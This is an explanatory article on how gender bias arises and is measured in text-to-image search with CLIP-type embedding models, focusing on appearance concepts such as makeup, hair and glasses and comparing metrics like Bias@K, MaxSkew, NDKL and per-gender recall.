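# Gender bias in image search with vision-language embeddings: appearance concepts such as makeup and hairstyle

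## How text search over images works and when its results are biased

Text-to-image search finds pictures in a collection by comparing them with a typed phrase, without needing captions or tags. A vision-language embedding model turns the phrase and each picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embeddings share one space, where a picture lies close to the texts that describe it. The best-known such model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Most published tests of gender bias in these searches use CLIP or open reproductions of it.

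A search for "a person wearing makeup" works the same way as a search for "a red bicycle", but it returns people, so the share of women in the results can be measured. That share can be very high or very low for appearance concepts, which are queries about how a person looks, such as makeup, long hair, a beard, glasses or a suit. Whether the imbalance is a fault depends on whether the photographs in the collection justify it and on what the search is for.

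### Contrastive training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce an embedding for every image and every text in the batch, and the training program scores all N × N combinations. Only N of these are real pairs, and the other N² − N, a little over a billion, are mismatches. The program then adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of real pairs move closer together and those of mismatches move apart.

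In symbols, write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity score between image $i$ and text $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

which is small when the image's own text outscores every other text in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, which the training also adjusts, sets how heavily a close rival counts. A mirrored term compares each text with all the images, and the full loss averages the two.

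The loss formula has no term for what a caption is about, so any image feature that helps identify the right text lowers the loss. If texts about makeup mostly accompany photographs of women, a feminine face becomes useful evidence for the word "makeup", even when no makeup is visible.

Newer models differ mainly in how they are built and trained. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of every image-text combination. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large vision-language model that already handles images and text together, but also trains it contrastively and ranks by the same similarity score. Commercial services also sell shared-space embeddings, including Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Cohere's Embed v4, both covered in *Visual Product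 Search Benchmark* (2026). All of these models use the same basic mechanism, but measurements made on CLIP may not apply to them.

### From a phrase to a ranked list

Suppose someone types "a photo of a person wearing makeup". The image encoder has already embedded every photograph in the collection, and a database holds the results. The text encoder now turns the phrase into an embedding of the same length, 512 numbers in the CLIP version behind VibE, an error-analysis tool that Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, built at Apple. The similarity score between the phrase's embedding $t$ and an image's embedding $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

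$$\cos(t, v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\|t\| \, \|v\|}$$

The similarity score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The program computes it for every image and sorts the collection from highest to lowest. The score compares the whole picture with the whole phrase, and anything else the model associates with the phrase also affects it. No separate step checks the lips or eyelids for makeup.

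Some systems add a second stage that reranks the results of the embedding search. The reranker that Li and colleagues supply processes the phrase and one candidate image together and estimates whether they match, which leaves more room for checking details. But if it receives only the top candidates from the embedding search, it cannot recover an image of a man in makeup that the search ranked too low to pass on.

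The ranking covers the whole collection, so a search needs a rule for how many images to return. A top-K search returns the K images with the highest scores. If the query is for makeup and only half that many images show it, the highest-scoring images without makeup fill the remaining places. A threshold search returns every image above a chosen score, so the number of results depends on the query and the collection.

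An image search page is the familiar case of top-K, since viewers look at only the first screen or two. People who explore a dataset often work the same way. *SeeSaw* (2022) lists some of their reasons for exploring: extending what an object detector can recognise, improving the test cases for an existing model, or finding out what a large image collection contains. It also found that CLIP's search quality varies widely between queries on the same collection, so a good result for "bicycle" doesn't guarantee a good one for "wheelchair".

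Engineers also use text search to pick out a subgroup on which to test another model. *VISLIX* (2025) describes AdaVision, a tool that retrieves images by natural language for repeated rounds of such testing. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked 180 guesses from study participants about where an object detector failed. For each guess, they ranked photographs by CLIP score, looked through the highest-scoring ones and labelled by hand up to the first 40 that matched. A threshold is more natural when the engineer wants the entire subgroup rather than a sample, and VibE lets users fetch the closest images and then adjust the cut-off.

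### Perceived gender

Measuring the gender balance of search results requires a gender label for each person pictured. In most published tests, this label records perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier assigns from the picture. Much of the evidence on appearance concepts relies on CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Male". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, stress that this label reflects an outsider's classification, not biological sex or the person's own identity. CelebA's documentation contains little information about who assigned the label, how they settled ambiguous cases or how consistent they were. Because the label is yes-or-no, results based on it cannot address non-binary people.

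This matters less for studying a search engine, because the model, like the annotators, has only the picture. A more serious problem is that people judge gender partly by makeup and hair. An annotator who sees a man in full makeup may leave "Male" unticked, and the photograph then counts as a woman with makeup. According to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), annotators also applied some of CelebA's attributes differently depending on perceived gender. Statistics on who wears makeup in CelebA therefore probably overstate the difference between men and women somewhat, though nobody can tell by how much from the labels alone.

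### Three reference shares

Search results are skewed only relative to a reference share, meaning the proportion of women and men they should contain. Researchers use three reference shares: half women and half men, the share of each gender in the collection, and the share of each gender among people who have the attribute. These can differ widely. In CelebA, about 42% of faces are labeled "Male", but men account for 79% of the faces with eyeglasses and 99.8% of those with neckties, according to the counts in *SwordBench* (2026). *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) reports that the share of women among CelebA faces with heavy makeup rounds to 1.0. The table shows how many men there would be in 100 results under each reference share.

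| Reference share | "glasses" | "necktie" | "heavy makeup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share in the collection | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Share among people with the attribute | 79 | nearly 100 | about 0 |

An even split between men and women is an appealing standard for "doctor" because the word implies no gender, there are many doctors of both genders, and a screen full of men misleads the viewer about who practises medicine. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pictures of scientists for recruiting material. If those pictures keep leaving out some groups, members of those groups may conclude that science is not for them. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) also deliberately evaluates CLIP against a neutral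 standard, while acknowledging that most heads of large American firms are men. For some occupations, the choice between an even split and the real proportions hardly matters, because women are underrepresented by either standard. Celis and Keswani cite a study in which women were 28% of American chief executives but only 10% of the top 100 Google results for "CEO".

Whether search results for makeup count as biased depends on which standard is used. A search of CelebA for "heavy makeup" that returned 100 women and no men would be as unbalanced as possible by the first standard and about right by the third. Requiring an even split also lowers precision, the fraction of returned images that show the concept, once the men who wear makeup run out and the rest of their half has to be filled with men who don't. A picture editor may still want an even mix to show that makeup is for anyone. But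 that is a choice about what to display, and an uneven result does not prove that the model ranked any images wrongly.

The gender balance of the whole collection is a suitable benchmark for some queries. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses it to score searches on Flickr30K, a set of captioned everyday photographs, and gives "a person in a suit" as an example of a phrase that should be neutral. Whether it is neutral depends on who wears suits in the photographs. On CelebA, a search for neckties that made no mistakes would score very badly by this measure.

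Ali and colleagues propose judging a search by a standard that depends on whether people from different backgrounds would mostly agree on the label. If they would, as with glasses or a necklace, recall (the fraction of images showing the concept that the search returns) should be the same for every group, such as women and men. If the label is a matter of opinion, as with "a funny person", there is no agreed answer to reproduce, and the groups should appear at equal rates or in equal numbers, depending on the purpose. Ali and colleagues also criticise an earlier test of CLIP for not accounting for how many men and women the collection held. In that test, which *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also summarises, about 6.4 of the top 10 images for gender-neutral queries showed men.

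Lipstick counts as factual under this rule, but "natural makeup" is much less clear. A third approach lets whoever runs the search choose the target proportions. The method in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (2024) takes a reference set of images as input and matches its proportions, whether or not they are equal. For most questions about appearance concepts, and certainly for choosing a test subgroup, each gender's share among people with the attribute seems the right place to start.

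### Skew in the collection and skew from the model

A hypothetical collection of 10,000 portraits has 6,000 of women and 4,000 of men. In it, 3,000 of the women and 60 of the men wear makeup, so women are 98% of the wearers. A search that finds 80% of the wearers of each gender, and nobody else, returns 2,400 women and 48 men. The results are also 98% women, and all of that skew comes from the collection.

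A model that partly confuses makeup with femininity finds the same 2,400 women, but it also ranks 300 women without makeup high enough to be included, and ranks men with makeup so low that only 30 of the 60 are included. The result is 2,700 women and 30 men, or 98.9% women. The share of women has changed by less than one percentage point, even though one in nine of the women returned wears no makeup and recall for men has fallen from 80% to 50%. When an attribute belongs almost entirely to one gender, a gender count can therefore miss nearly all of the model's errors.

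In the standard example on this subject, Yuan and colleagues searched CelebA for "makeup" and got mostly images of women. Given CelebA's labels, a perfect search would also have returned mostly women, so the result is consistent with a biased model but doesn't establish that the model is biased.

Other evidence does suggest that models add skew. Celis and Keswani searched CelebA for "smiling" with a facial-attribute classifier, an older kind of system than CLIP, and all of the top 50 images showed women. When they adjusted the search for diversity, 32% of the results showed men and accuracy did not fall, so the dataset contained smiling men whom the original search had ranked too low to appear in the top 50. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that CLIP scored photographs of male medical professionals 0.02 higher than those of female ones for "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse".

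Real photographs of men and women also differ in clothing, pose and lighting, which could explain some of that gap. Hausladen and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic faces, in which they could vary one attribute and hold the rest fixed. Even for "a photo of a person", with no adjective, CLIP gave Asian women significantly higher scores than the other groups and Black men significantly lower ones. A difference like that could skew a ranking even without any effect from the word "makeup".

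The amount of gender bias varies between models. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often a model matches images of random objects to "men" rather than "women". The larger version of the original SigLIP did so more than 85% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. For SigLIP 2 at the same size, the excess was 7.3 points. The test used images of objects, not faces, so it doesn't show how either model would rank images of men with makeup.

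### When "makeup" stands in for "women"

Search results skewed toward one gender can produce a false finding in model testing, while for someone browsing pictures they are mostly an annoyance or a slight. An engineer who suspects that a model fails on faces with makeup might search for "makeup", run the model on the results and compare its error with the error on the whole collection. If the results are nearly all women, the engineer is largely comparing women with everyone, and any difference may have nothing to do with makeup. A better ranking would not fix this if the collection itself is skewed.

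Yuan and colleagues describe a session in which gender may have skewed a result about glasses. An engineer was testing a face-reconstruction model on CelebA, and the images retrieved for "glasses" had a notably higher average error than the dataset as a whole. In a separate check, the error was significantly higher for "man, male" than for "woman, female". About four in five CelebA faces with eyeglasses are men's, so part of the glasses gap could simply reflect the gender gap. The engineer also looked at individual failures and saw that hats and glasses led to blurred or wrong features. This is decent evidence that glasses matter, but the averages can't show how much. For makeup, the bias would run the other way. The model reconstructs women better, so a mostly female makeup subgroup would look easy to reconstruct even if makeup did some harm.

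The remedy is to compare similar groups, such as women with makeup and women without. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) applied a version of this to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Women in two of its datasets had many more images with makeup than men did, so the researchers selected images so that both genders had equal numbers with and without it. In one dataset, the rate at which the system failed to match two photographs of the same woman was already comparable to the rate for men, and it fell further. In the other, the system still did worse on women than on men, but by less, which suggests that makeup accounted for part of the apparent effect of gender.

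That kind of control group is hard to assemble with text search because CLIP handles negation poorly. Yuan and colleagues found this with queries like "not wearing hat", so searching for "a woman not wearing makeup" won't reliably return women without makeup.

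## How gender bias in search results is measured

Researchers measure gender bias in image search in two main ways. Some run a search, count the women and men among the top results, and compare the counts with a reference share. Others skip the ranking and compare a text's average similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men. Suppose a collection has photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 400 of the women and 40 of the men wear makeup. The top 100 results for "a person wearing makeup" show 99 women and 1 man, all wearing makeup.

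### Bias@K, Skew and MaxSkew

Bias@K is the simplest count. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced it for tests of CLIP and of an older search model. For a query $q$ it is

$$\text{Bias@}K(q) = \frac{N_m - N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

where $N_m$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of images in the top K that show only men and only women. It runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). The makeup search gets (1 − 99)/100 = −0.98.

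The formula uses an equal split between men and women as its reference, so it can't account for who wears makeup. It also excludes images without people, so results showing one man and nine landscapes score +1. The figure researchers publish for a model is the signed average over many queries, so a model that scored −0.98 for makeup and +0.98 for neckties would average zero across the two.

Skew comes from recruiting. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it at LinkedIn to check whether searches for job candidates returned women and men in the intended proportions. For a gender $g$,

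$$\text{Skew}_g\text{@}K = \ln \frac{p_g}{r_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the gender's share of the top K and $r_g$ is its reference share. Zero means the two are equal. The logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so twice the reference share gives 0.69 and half of it gives −0.69. (The worked example in the LinkedIn paper prints −0.3 for one half, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

Unlike Bias@K, Skew can be computed against different reference shares, and the choice can make the same 100 photographs look heavily biased or almost fair. Women are half of the collection, and against that share their skew is ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68. But they are 400 of the 440 people wearing makeup, or 90.9%, and against that share their skew is only ln(0.99/0.909) = 0.09.

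Researchers usually report MaxSkew, the larger of the two genders' skews, averaged over queries. Berg and colleagues introduced it for CLIP in 2022, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. With two genders, MaxSkew always describes the over-represented one, so it is a poor measure when that gender also dominates the reference share. Measured against the wearers, a top 100 with no men would have a MaxSkew of only ln(1/0.909) = 0.095, so the 0.09 above, though small, is nearly the highest possible value for women. The men's skew is −2.21 because they have about a ninth of the places that would match their share of the wearers. Geyik and colleagues defined MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group, to measure this kind of under-representation, but tests of vision-language models seldom include it.

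A further problem is that skew can be undefined for very small groups. If no man appears in the results, the men's skew is the logarithm of zero. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists* (2022) points out that the reference share can also be zero, especially for combined groups such as men over 90. In CelebA, men with heavy makeup have a reference share close to zero.

Papers also define "skew" differently. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, leave out the logarithm, so a proportional result scores 1. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* takes the absolute value of each skew before choosing the largest. For the makeup search, measured against the collection, that version gives 3.91 (from the skew for men), while the usual MaxSkew gives 0.68.

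### NDKL and normalized entropy

Bias@K and Skew@K are the same whether the one man comes first or last in the top 100. Since people look mainly at the first results, Geyik and colleagues added a measure that depends on rank, the normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)} \sum_{g} p_{i,g} \ln\frac{p_{i,g}}{r_g}$$

Here $p_{i,g}$ is the share of gender $g$ among the first $i$ results. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another and is zero when they match. The calculation finds this divergence for the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, then takes a weighted average. The weight is 1 at rank 1, one half at rank 3 and 0.15 at rank 100, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights.

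With a reference share of half women and half men, the makeup search has an NDKL of 0.69 if the man is at rank 100 and about 0.51 if he is at rank 1. That difference is sensible, but NDKL is hard to interpret. It has no sign, so a list dominated by men and a list equally dominated by women score the same. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) adds that opposite imbalances at different ranks don't cancel, so if women are scarce near the top and overrepresented further down, both imbalances can raise the score.

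NDKL cannot reach zero in practice, because the first result on its own is always all one gender. Even ten results that alternate perfectly between women and men score 0.16. An NDKL of 0.19 for a short list therefore indicates much less bias than it might seem to.

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the top K divides among groups. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used it to audit four CLIP-type models with a list of 374 words. For $n$ groups it is

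$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

The formula gives 1 for an even split between women and men and 0 for a single-gender result. The makeup search scores 0.08. A search that returned women and men in the same proportion as makeup wearers, 91 to 9, would score only 0.44, so an even split is the benchmark in this formula too.

Hamidieh and colleagues ran their searches on FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs. They argue that because each image shows only a face, any association must come from the model. This is reasonable for "CEO", which isn't visible in a face, but fails for makeup, a beard or long hair, because the model may have recognised them in the photograph.

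### Recall by gender

Unlike the measures so far, precision and recall depend on whether the people in the results match the query. In the makeup search, precision is 100% because all 100 people returned wear makeup. Recall is 99/400 = 24.8% for women and 1/40 = 2.5% for men, so a woman in makeup is about ten times as likely to appear as a man in makeup.

Neither figure could be very high, because only 100 of the 440 wearers can appear in the top 100. The relevant measure is the gap between them. If gender made no difference to how the wearers ranked, recall would be about 22.7% for both genders, and the top 100 would include at most one man in only about one in 3,700 searches.

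The table compares this result with three others from the same collection.

| Top 100 | Bias@100 | MaxSkew against the collection | MaxSkew against wearers | Precision | Recall for women | Recall for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 women and 1 man, all in makeup | −0.98 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 100% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| 91 women and 9 men, all in makeup | −0.82 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 100% | 22.8% | 22.5% |
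| 91 women in makeup, 9 men without it | −0.82 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 91% | 22.8% | 0% |
| 50 women in makeup, 40 men in makeup, 10 men without it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 90% | 12.5% | 100% |

Bias@100 and MaxSkew against the collection both rate the evenly split result as better, even though it contains ten mistakes and only half as many of the women as it could. MaxSkew against wearers does better, but it gives a perfect score to a search that finds no men in makeup and returns men without makeup instead, a failure that only recall for each gender reveals.

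Geyik and colleagues explain that if the reference share is each group's share of everyone who meets the search criteria, and every result meets them, then a skew of zero means equal recall for each group. LinkedIn used this standard for its recruiters. Tests of vision-language models have borrowed the formula but generally use shares from the whole collection or an even split, which amounts to assuming that women and men meet the criteria equally often.

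To measure recall, someone must label the attribute across the entire collection, not just in the top 100. The estimate is also rough for a small group, since each of the 40 men changes recall by 2.5 percentage points. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) reports MaxSkew and a recall-based measure that compares how often CLIP picks the right caption for a picture of a woman and for a picture of a man. But this measure tests matching images to text, and good captions for men in general wouldn't guarantee that a search finds the men in makeup.

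### VisoGender and the role of chance

One way to avoid the argument over reference shares is to build a collection with equal numbers of each gender for every query. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) built one, *VISOGENDER*, for 23 occupations and labelled its 690 images for perceived gender. In 230 images, a worker appears with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope. In the other 460, the worker appears with a second person, such as a patient.

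The retrieval test uses 20 two-person images for each occupation, ten with a masculine-looking worker and ten with a feminine-looking one. Each model ranks the images by similarity to a neutral caption like "the doctor and their patient". The table gives averages across occupations for six CLIP-type models. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows what a random ranking would produce.

| Model | Bias@5 | Bias@10 | MaxSkew@5 | MaxSkew@10 |
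|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| SLIP | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| DeCLIP | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| FILIP | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Hall and colleagues conclude that all the models lean towards retrieving men, but the evidence is uneven. The MaxSkew values are about what chance would give, partly because five results can't divide evenly, which makes 0.18 the lowest possible MaxSkew@5. Bias@K is more informative because random errors cancel in the average. Random rankings of 23 occupations would usually give a Bias@10 within 0.1 of zero. CLIP and DeCLIP exceed that, with men averaging about 5.8 of the top ten results, so their bias is probably real. The Bias@10 values for SLIP and FILIP could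 easily be noise, as could most of the Bias@5 values. When Hall and colleagues reversed the caption to "the patient and their doctor", SLIP's Bias@5 went from 0.06 to −0.18.

In the dataset's second test, the model chooses between captions with "his" and "her". CLIP chose correctly more often for women, by 14 percentage points when the picture showed one person and 27 when it showed two. Because CLIP leaned towards men in retrieval but chose pronouns more accurately for women, a claim that it is biased "against women" or "against men" needs to specify the task.

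VisoGender covers only occupations. A version for appearance would need equal numbers of images of women and men with makeup, which may be hard to collect. Even for occupations, Hall and colleagues couldn't find five usable images of a feminine-looking plumber with a masculine-looking client.

### Association scores

A ranking of 20 images throws away most of the information in the similarity scores. An association score uses all of them. Hamidieh and colleagues define it, for a text $t$ and with $W$ and $M$ as the images of women and men, as

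$$A(t) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{v \in W} \cos(t,v) - \operatorname{mean}_{v \in M} \cos(t,v)}{\operatorname{sd}_{v \in W \cup M} \cos(t,v)}$$

A value of 1 means the text's similarity to images of women is, on average, one standard deviation higher than its similarity to images of men. Statisticians call this kind of quantity Cohen's effect size.

The association score for search is based on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of 2017, which measures stereotypes in word embeddings. WEAT can, for example, compare women's and men's names by their similarity to words for family and career. For each name, it subtracts the average similarity to the career words from the average similarity to the family words. It then averages these differences separately for women's and men's names, subtracts one average from the other and divides by the standard deviation. A later version, the Image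 Embedding Association Test, replaces the words with images. The score for search uses images in place of the names and a single text in place of the family and career words.

The association score doesn't depend on a choice of K, so it is steadier than a count of the top results. But it can't distinguish a model that recognises makeup from one that scores women higher. A perfect makeup detector, which gives every wearer in the example collection a score of 1 and everyone else 0, has an association score of 0.87 only because more women than men wear makeup. A model that cannot detect makeup, but whose scores are normally distributed within each gender and average one standard deviation higher for women, has an association score of 0.89. The detector's top 100 would all be wearing makeup. The other model's top 100 would include about 90 women and ten men, and only about 36 of the 100 would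 be wearing makeup. Calculating the score separately for people with and without makeup would distinguish the two models.

In the second model, ranking also magnifies small differences. If the gap between women and men were only half a standard deviation, women would still take about 74 of the top 100 places, because the top places come from the far end of the distribution.

Even two random groups of faces produce a nonzero association score, so the score needs a baseline. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, calculated one with a label-swap null model. They compared 220 face photographs, half of women and half of men, with short statements about occupations and activities. Their score was the difference between the two groups' averages, without dividing by the standard deviation. They then pooled the faces, split them at random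 into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculated the score, so any remaining difference came from chance. They also resampled the images 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

For four versions of CLIP, the average size of the association was 1.84 to 2.00 times the baseline, so about half of the measured association would have appeared even if the groups were unrelated to gender.

The method is worth copying, but the detailed results are not reliable. Five of the six category scores lie outside their confidence intervals. Domestic labour, for example, has a score of 1.18 with an interval from 0.097 to 0.080, whose lower limit is above its upper one. It is also hard to see how the difference between two average cosines could be as large as 1.18. The paper gives the number of statements as 150 in one place and 320 in another. It also scores domestic labour as male and technical labour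 as female, although its most male statements include "carpenter" and "engineer" and its most female include "caregiver".

### When photographs differ in more than gender

A label swap can show that a model treats two sets of photographs differently, but not that gender is the reason. Women in one set may smile more, or stand in front of different backgrounds. Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic face images from a dataset that Liang and colleagues built to avoid such differences. Liang's team started from 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, a woman and a man in each of three racial groups, keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then varied age, smile, lighting and pose one at a time, and collected nine human ratings of each attribute to check that the changes had worked and that each face still looked like the same person.

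Hausladen and colleagues took the similarity between a face and a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", and subtracted the similarity between the same face and "a photo of a person". This corrects for CLIP giving some groups higher similarity scores for any phrase about a person. Smiling changed the result more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. When they repeated the analysis on two sets of ordinary photographs, the differences between demographic groups became less distinct. Using photographs without controlling for factors such as smiling and lighting can therefore hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

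A search engine doesn't make that subtraction, so the head start still affects its rankings. The synthetic faces also don't systematically vary makeup or hairstyle, so if the image generator tends to put makeup on women, the effect of makeup gets counted as an effect of gender. The results are for a single version of CLIP.

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (ICCV 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined how far such differences distort the usual tests. They balanced each of four sets of real photographs (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE) for gender, so random guesses would be right half the time. They then trained classifiers to guess the person's gender without a clear view of the person. One classifier had only a list of the objects in the picture, another had the background with the person blacked out, and others had only the colours or the lighting, reduced to an 8 by 8 grid.

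They then blacked out some of the objects in the photographs, blurred the background, shifted the colours or changed the brightness. They measured MaxSkew@1000 again on the edited photographs for five CLIP-type models, with neutral prompts about occupations and character. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32 with the strongest version of each edit, including the range over the four sets.

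| Feature | Accuracy in guessing gender from it | Change in MaxSkew@1000 after editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71–81% | 15–24% |
| Background | 58–66% | 6–51% |
| Colour | 56–68% | 3–7% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | 1–3% |

Blacking out just 10% of the objects changed this model's MaxSkew by 16.6% on average. The small effect of lighting suggests that editing a photograph doesn't by itself change the measure much. In one search with a SigLIP model for "a photo of an unkind person", slightly blurring the backgrounds replaced nine of the top ten images. The edits also changed which models scored as least biased.

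Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests reflect responses to these other features "rather than actual gender bias". For CLIP-type models, that conclusion is stronger than their results support. A change of 20% would move a MaxSkew of 0.30 to 0.24 or 0.36, so most of the measured skew would remain. The published changes are absolute values, so they don't show whether the bias rose or fell. The results do rule out choosing between two models whose MaxSkew differs by 10 or 20%. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing the sensitivity to such edits alongside every bias score, which seems right. However, people looking at a page of results still see a skew even if it comes from kitchens in the background.

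A model's measured gender bias depends on which photographs are used to test it. Ramos and colleagues used their recall-based measure to compare 29 CLIP models on 4,614 images from PHASE, and then on groups of similar images within that set. A model's overall bias rank barely predicted its rank on sports pictures (rank correlation −0.01) or pictures with guitars (−0.12). The model that was fourth least biased overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. A low bias score on one kind of image, such as street scenes, is therefore weak evidence of low bias on another, such as portraits.

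### Where the gender labels come from

Every measure in this section also depends on how images were labeled as showing men or women. Wang and colleagues took the labels from the five captions that accompany each photograph in their two datasets. An image counted as male if at least one caption had a masculine word and none had a feminine one. This rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it removes people whose gender the caption writers didn't mention and anyone whom one writer called a man and another a woman. Men in makeup and women with very short hair, the people a test of appearance concepts most needs, are probably more likely than most to be excluded this way.

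Human annotators can label every image, as in VisoGender and CelebA, but they rely partly on hair and makeup. Classifiers can label more images, but they also rely partly on these cues. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's 2018 commercial gender classifier on photographs of members of parliament. It correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. They also trained a smaller network on CelebA and found that it used lip and eye makeup as strong evidence that a face was a woman's.

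Other classifiers rely on different cues. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes testing the classifier that comes with FairFace on edited versions of a few faces. Adding makeup barely changed the classifier's output, short hair led to the label "male" even when the face had makeup, and removing most of a man's facial hair changed the label to "female". This sample is too small to show which cue matters most, but the difference between the two studies means that the error in a bias score may depend on which classifier produced the labels.

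Labelling gender with a classifier becomes circular for appearance concepts, because the classifier may judge gender partly by hairstyle or makeup. If it labels the results of a search for "short hair", it will count some of the short-haired women as men, and the search will look more skewed towards men than it is. The effect is harder to predict for makeup. If a classifier mislabelled 20 of the 40 men in the example as women, women's share of the makeup wearers would rise from 90.9% to 95.5%. The 20 men still labelled as men would probably be the most masculine-looking, whom a search for makeup is least likely to find. Measured recall for men would then be too low, and the mislabelled men would raise measured recall for women.

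Ghosh and colleagues studied how errors in inferred gender labels affect rankings of people. DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, tended to label women as men. They found that such errors can make a ranking look fair by the inferred labels when it is unfair by the true ones, and they advise against using inferred labels to correct rankings unless the labels are extremely accurate. Hall and colleagues suggest that a stock-photo company could supply the pronouns that the people pictured use for themselves, which would not depend on how anyone interprets their hair or makeup.

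## Which appearance concepts are tied to one gender

When a search for an appearance concept returns mostly one gender, the reason depends on the concept. Some words imply a gender. English speakers use "handsome" mostly for men and "pretty" mostly for women, so a search for "a handsome person" that returns men matches common usage. Whether a search engine should follow that usage is debatable, but the result isn't a recognition error.

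Beards and makeup are visible features, each found mostly in one gender, so a search that returns mostly that gender is not in itself an error. The errors to look for are in how the search ranks exceptions, such as placing a man in lipstick below women wearing none.

Brown hair, blond hair, glasses and suits are common among both women and men. If almost all the images returned for one of these show the same gender, the model is more likely to be the cause than it would be in a search for makeup. The image collection still needs checking, because most CelebA faces with glasses are men's.

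Much of the published evidence on "appearance" concerns words like "handsome", so we can learn little from it about makeup or glasses. How closely a concept is tied to one gender also depends on the image collection. Long hair is usually more common among women, but the gap is much narrower than for makeup, and a collection of rock-concert photographs might have no gap.

### Commercial labels for photographs of Congress

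Some of the clearest evidence about hair and clothing comes from image labelling, in which a program returns words that describe a photograph. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) focused on Google Cloud Vision and repeated the analysis on Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision. Outsiders can't inspect how these commercial services work, so the results describe the products as they were at the time.

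The researchers used official portraits of members of the 115th United States Congress, which first met in January 2017. Everyone in these portraits has the same job, wears business clothes, looks at the camera and fills most of the frame, usually in front of a plain background. The setting is therefore unlikely to explain any differences between the labels given to women and men. The researchers also collected 198,170 images that the members posted on Twitter.

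The labels differed sharply between genders. Biometric Update's article on the study, *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best*, lists the ten labels that Google's service attached most often to portraits of each gender.

| Men | Women |
|---|---|
| official | smile |
| businessperson | chin |
| spokesperson | outerwear |
| speaker | hairstyle |
| suit | portrait |
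| elder | television presenter |
| gentleman | long hair |
| person | brown hair |
| necktie | hair coloring |
| public speaking | girl |

Four of the ten labels for women are about hair, and 19 of the top 25 describe appearance. Overall, Schwemmer and colleagues found three times as many labels about physical appearance on images of women as on images of men. Some of these labels, such as "chin", would fit the men just as well.

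Input's *AI facial recognition software has a gender bias problem* describes a pair of portraits from the study in which Steve Daines and Lucille Roybal-Allard both wear formal clothes and stand in front of a flag. The labels for Daines included "suit", "business" and "official", while those for Roybal-Allard included "black hair", "chin", "hairstyle" and "television presenter".

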